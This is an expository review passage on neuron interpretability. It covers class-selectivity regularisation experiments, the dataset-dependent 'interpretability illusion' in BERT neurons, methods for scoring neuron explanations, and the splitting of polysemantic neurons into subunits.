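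### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place, so Leavitt and Morcos changed what the network learns. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term for selectivity:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI.

The sum is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's probability for class c. μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it, and when α is positive, training increases it. They did not apply this term to the output layer, because that layer has to be selective to name a class.

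They trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing selectivity to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and reducing it below 0.10 made accuracy worse. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by more than half had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by about 95% lowered accuracy by around two points.

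Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

The experiment is good evidence that these networks learn more class selectivity than they need. The gain of two points doesn't prove that selectivity had been lowering the network's accuracy, since other constraints on training can also improve accuracy on new images. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, the experiment covers only image classifiers. It also didn't test selectivity for features such as wheels or fur.

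A network could also satisfy the penalty by spreading a dog signal over many neurons, so that no single neuron is selective but some direction still is. In one of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes of axes. Penalised networks differed more from normal networks than they did from each other across random seeds, which should not have happened if the penalty had only rotated the selectivity away from the neurons.

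That comparison shows that the layers had changed, but not that they had lost selectivity. To test for that loss more directly, the researchers searched each layer for the rotation that made its axes as class-selective as possible, which gave an upper bound on the selectivity available in any set of axes. This bound fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed selectivity from the network and not just moved it to other axes.

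The last two convolutional layers were an exception. Their upper bound hardly changed, no matter how strong the penalty was, so they still contained directions about as class-selective as before, whatever happened to their individual neurons. This fits the ResNet-50 ablation results, in which class-selective units mattered most near the output.

### Selectivity early in training

It is odd that networks learn so many class-selective neurons if they don't need them. To find out why, Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, studied how selectivity changes during training. In a ResNet-50 learning to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers.

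They applied a very strong penalty, α = −20, to those layers. When the penalty began at the start of training, the network learned much less well and never caught up while the penalty stayed on. When it began after one to five epochs, accuracy was nearly the same as without it. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse with a penalty that began at the start than with one that began at epoch 5. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as crude shortcuts, which later layers use until the network learns something better. They think the selective neurons in a trained network are mostly left over from that early stage.

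The timing clearly matters, but it's less clear that the network needs the early burst of selectivity. A network guessing evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, while an average selectivity of 0.5 would add 10 to the loss at this strength. The penalty may have outweighed the classification task before the network had learned much. At α = −1, the strength that gave the best accuracy in the 2020 experiment, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. When the researchers switched off the strong penalty after four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20. Suppressing selectivity early seems to at least delay learning, but these experiments don't show that it does permanent damage.

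### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers too often trust a method because its results look right, and they use selectivity as an example. They ask for claims that an experiment could prove wrong, and show how to build one from the statement that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this statement, because it isn't clear what "foundation" means. Predicting that feature-selective neurons exist is testable, but finding some would not show that the network uses them. A better prediction is that removing them will lower test accuracy.

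If a network relies on neurons that detect curves, removing those neurons should reduce its accuracy on images of round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network relies instead on a direction that represents curves across many neurons, removing that direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

By this standard, the reply from Zhou and colleagues was a better test than the original experiment, because it predicted which images the network would handle worse. But it compared neurons with random directions, which are easy to beat. A harder test would compare neurons with the best directions anyone can find for the same feature. Arora and colleagues did something close to this in 2026, when they compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoder features.

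## Do a neuron's top examples show what it represents?

A neuron's top examples can suggest different concepts depending on the dataset. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron appeared to detect song titles. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

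A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have called this a song neuron. Ablation might not have exposed the mistake, because the neuron is active on questions about songs and removing it could well affect how the model handles them. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for a pattern that looks consistent until someone changes the dataset.

### Patterns in neurons and random directions

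To find out how common the illusion is, they collected 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a second sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by the final layer's output vector at a marker that BERT adds to the start of every input. A "neuron" in this experiment is one coordinate of that vector.

Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any property that at least three shared. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

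| Source of the sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top examples had more in common than random sentences did, but this was as true of random directions as of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same thing in 2013 without a baseline or blind judges. The samples are small enough that a real difference of 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions could easily have gone unnoticed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper gives no confidence intervals.

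Neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had only one. It's unclear how many sets this average is based on. The results for the separate corpora add up to 25 neurons, which suggests that the percentages in the table count only one corpus per neuron.

### Why the label changes with the corpus

One cause is that the four corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector. The Quora sentences furthest along a direction are therefore far from the Wikipedia sentences furthest along it. Pooling the corpora doesn't necessarily help. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, the two ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining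 cases, the pooled top ten would all come from one corpus.

This explains why the patterns differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of the patterns to the same kind of clumping that can make random directions look meaningful in image networks. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences along almost any direction tend to be near each other.

To see how the two causes combine, suppose that sentence vectors have only two coordinates, that each corpus covers two subjects, and that the vectors for sentences on the same subject lie close together.

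| Subject | Corpus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Questions | 6 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics | Questions | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Battles | Encyclopedia | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Minerals | Encyclopedia | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Neuron 1's top examples are about songs in one corpus and battles in the other. The direction (−0.6, 0.8) is not a neuron, but its top examples are just as coherent, with mathematics in one corpus and minerals in the other. Neuron 2 is high for questions and low for encyclopedia sentences, so it does track something general. Its top examples, which are about mathematics in one corpus and battles in the other, don't show this.

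To test the explanation on BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another and to their nearest neighbours in the full space. If the pattern comes from a cluster of neighbours, these two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. But both figures are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local clusters.

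Some unusual sentences also turned up repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 different neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places for that corpus. These outliers can't fully explain the illusion, since it persisted when the researchers left out the most isolated 10%.

The annotators were a further source of error. One of them recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

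### Concepts that hold across corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that top examples can't tell apart:

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction, whatever the starting point. Being a question is a global concept along neuron 2 in the example above.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. Songs become more common along neuron 1 among the questions, but not in the encyclopedia.
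- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it keeps becoming more common.

To look for global concepts, they sorted a corpus by each neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a given token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. They did this for 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four corpora.

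Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend across the five groups, compared with the 1.7% (2/5!) expected if the groups were ordered at random. In all four corpora, 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend.

The 1.7% is the probability of a steady trend arising by chance in one corpus. For four independent random orderings, the probability is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. Chance would therefore be unlikely to produce even one pair with a steady trend in all four corpora among the roughly 700,000 pairs, but BERT has more than 13,000. In over three quarters of these, the trend went in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with the one in eight expected if the directions were unrelated.

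So BERT's coordinates carry some information that holds across very different kinds of text, but it is mostly not the kind that annotators name. The tokens with the steadiest trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Top examples revealed these trends poorly, perhaps because every sentence has many properties and the most conspicuous one may not be the one that matters.

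### Does the illusion affect other neurons?

The experiment covers only one model, BERT, and its units are coordinates of a layer's output. De Varda and colleagues later found only a small advantage for this kind of unit over random directions. The results are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons or feature maps. Even within BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked two earlier layers only informally.

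Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on another language model. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word may avoid the illusion, because they affect the output in the same way whatever the context. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two of the sources in the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. This gives the argument some support, but two sources are few, and the study didn't test whether labels based on one source held on another.

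*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) provides better evidence on how much MLP neurons depend on the choice of inputs. Wilam measured how every MLP neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, responds to 188 elements of Python. For the "for" loop, Wilam generated some prompts that contain a loop and others in which the word "for" has another role, such as in a comment. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code.

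Fresh prompts from the same generator gave nearly identical scores, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 between the two lists. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction.) Changing the proportions of different kinds of surrounding code moved the scores 2.34 times as far as fresh prompts did, to a similarity of roughly 0.92. The scores therefore depended on the mix of inputs but remained similar. Switching between mixes of short Python prompts is also a much smaller change than switching from Quora to novels.

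Wilam's comparison also shows that a label based on a word can be crude. Of the 5% of neurons that responded most to "for" in a loop, only about a quarter were also in the top 5% for "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. Chance would give an overlap of 5%, and repeating the measurement with fresh prompts gave 87%. The selected neurons did affect the model's behaviour. For 14 of the 16 elements tested, switching these neurons off raised prediction error more than switching off the same number of random neurons typically did.

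### Scoring a description beyond the top examples

The usual way to check a description of a neuron is to show people the neuron's top examples and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show the problem with this check in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, using a dataset with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three top examples, so the check can't distinguish between them.

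Intersection over union, which Network Dissection used to score image regions, does distinguish these descriptions. If we count whole pictures instead of pixels, "pet" scores 3/3, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 3/6.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting the labels. In one test they removed the concept's label from half of the inputs that had it, and in another they added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The score based on top examples alone never fell when they added wrong labels. Correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept passed both tests, as did intersection over union and three other methods. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top examples and random inputs, a common way to save money.

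Even with that lenient mixture, most automatic descriptions of neurons do badly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) discusses a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. A language model then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone. The predictions had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations for only about 1,000 neurons. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron lacks a clear meaning, since the description may be poor or the predicting model may have misapplied it.

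Human judges could assess descriptions across a whole dataset instead, but Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. They cut the cost of their own study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the images most likely to affect the score, correcting for that choice afterwards, and allowing for the 13% of judgements that raters got wrong. Across two vision models, the best descriptions were weighted combinations of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", rather than single concepts.

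These improvements fix the problem of looking only at the highest activations, but a description could still score well on every Quora question and fail on novels. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, address part of this problem by resampling the original dataset 100 times, labeling the neuron on each resampled set, and reporting enough labels to cover at least 95 of the 100 results. This shows when a label depends on a handful of images. But a resampled set of Quora questions still contains only Quora questions, so neuron 221 might be labeled a song neuron every time.

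The obvious remedy, which Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended in 2021, is to test each interpretation on several datasets. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, likewise warns against validating an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it. Feldhus and Kopf still list such tests as future work, so the practice doesn't seem to have become standard.

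Shi and colleagues point out that even a label that holds on every dataset would not show that the model uses the neuron as the label suggests. Researchers need interventions to show that, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that interventions can also mislead. Replacing an activation's value along one direction with its value from another input can change the model's answer as expected by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

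### Splitting a neuron with several meanings

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no single label describes it. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split such neurons in vision models into subunits that are easier to label. They start with the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly, then calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each activation. They group regions with similar contributions and create a subunit for each group.

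Suppose a neuron adds 2 times a fur signal to 3 times a signal for strings, and so responds to both dogs and violins. The method would replace the neuron with two subunits, one computing 2 × fur and the other 3 × strings. They add up to the original value, so the network's output doesn't change. When a signal doesn't clearly belong to one group, the method splits its weight equally between the subunits.

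Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, only approximate the activations they replace. But splitting a neuron into subunits still begins with top examples from a chosen dataset, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset determines which concepts the method can find. If the dataset had no violins, the neuron would still respond to them, but no subunit would isolate that response.
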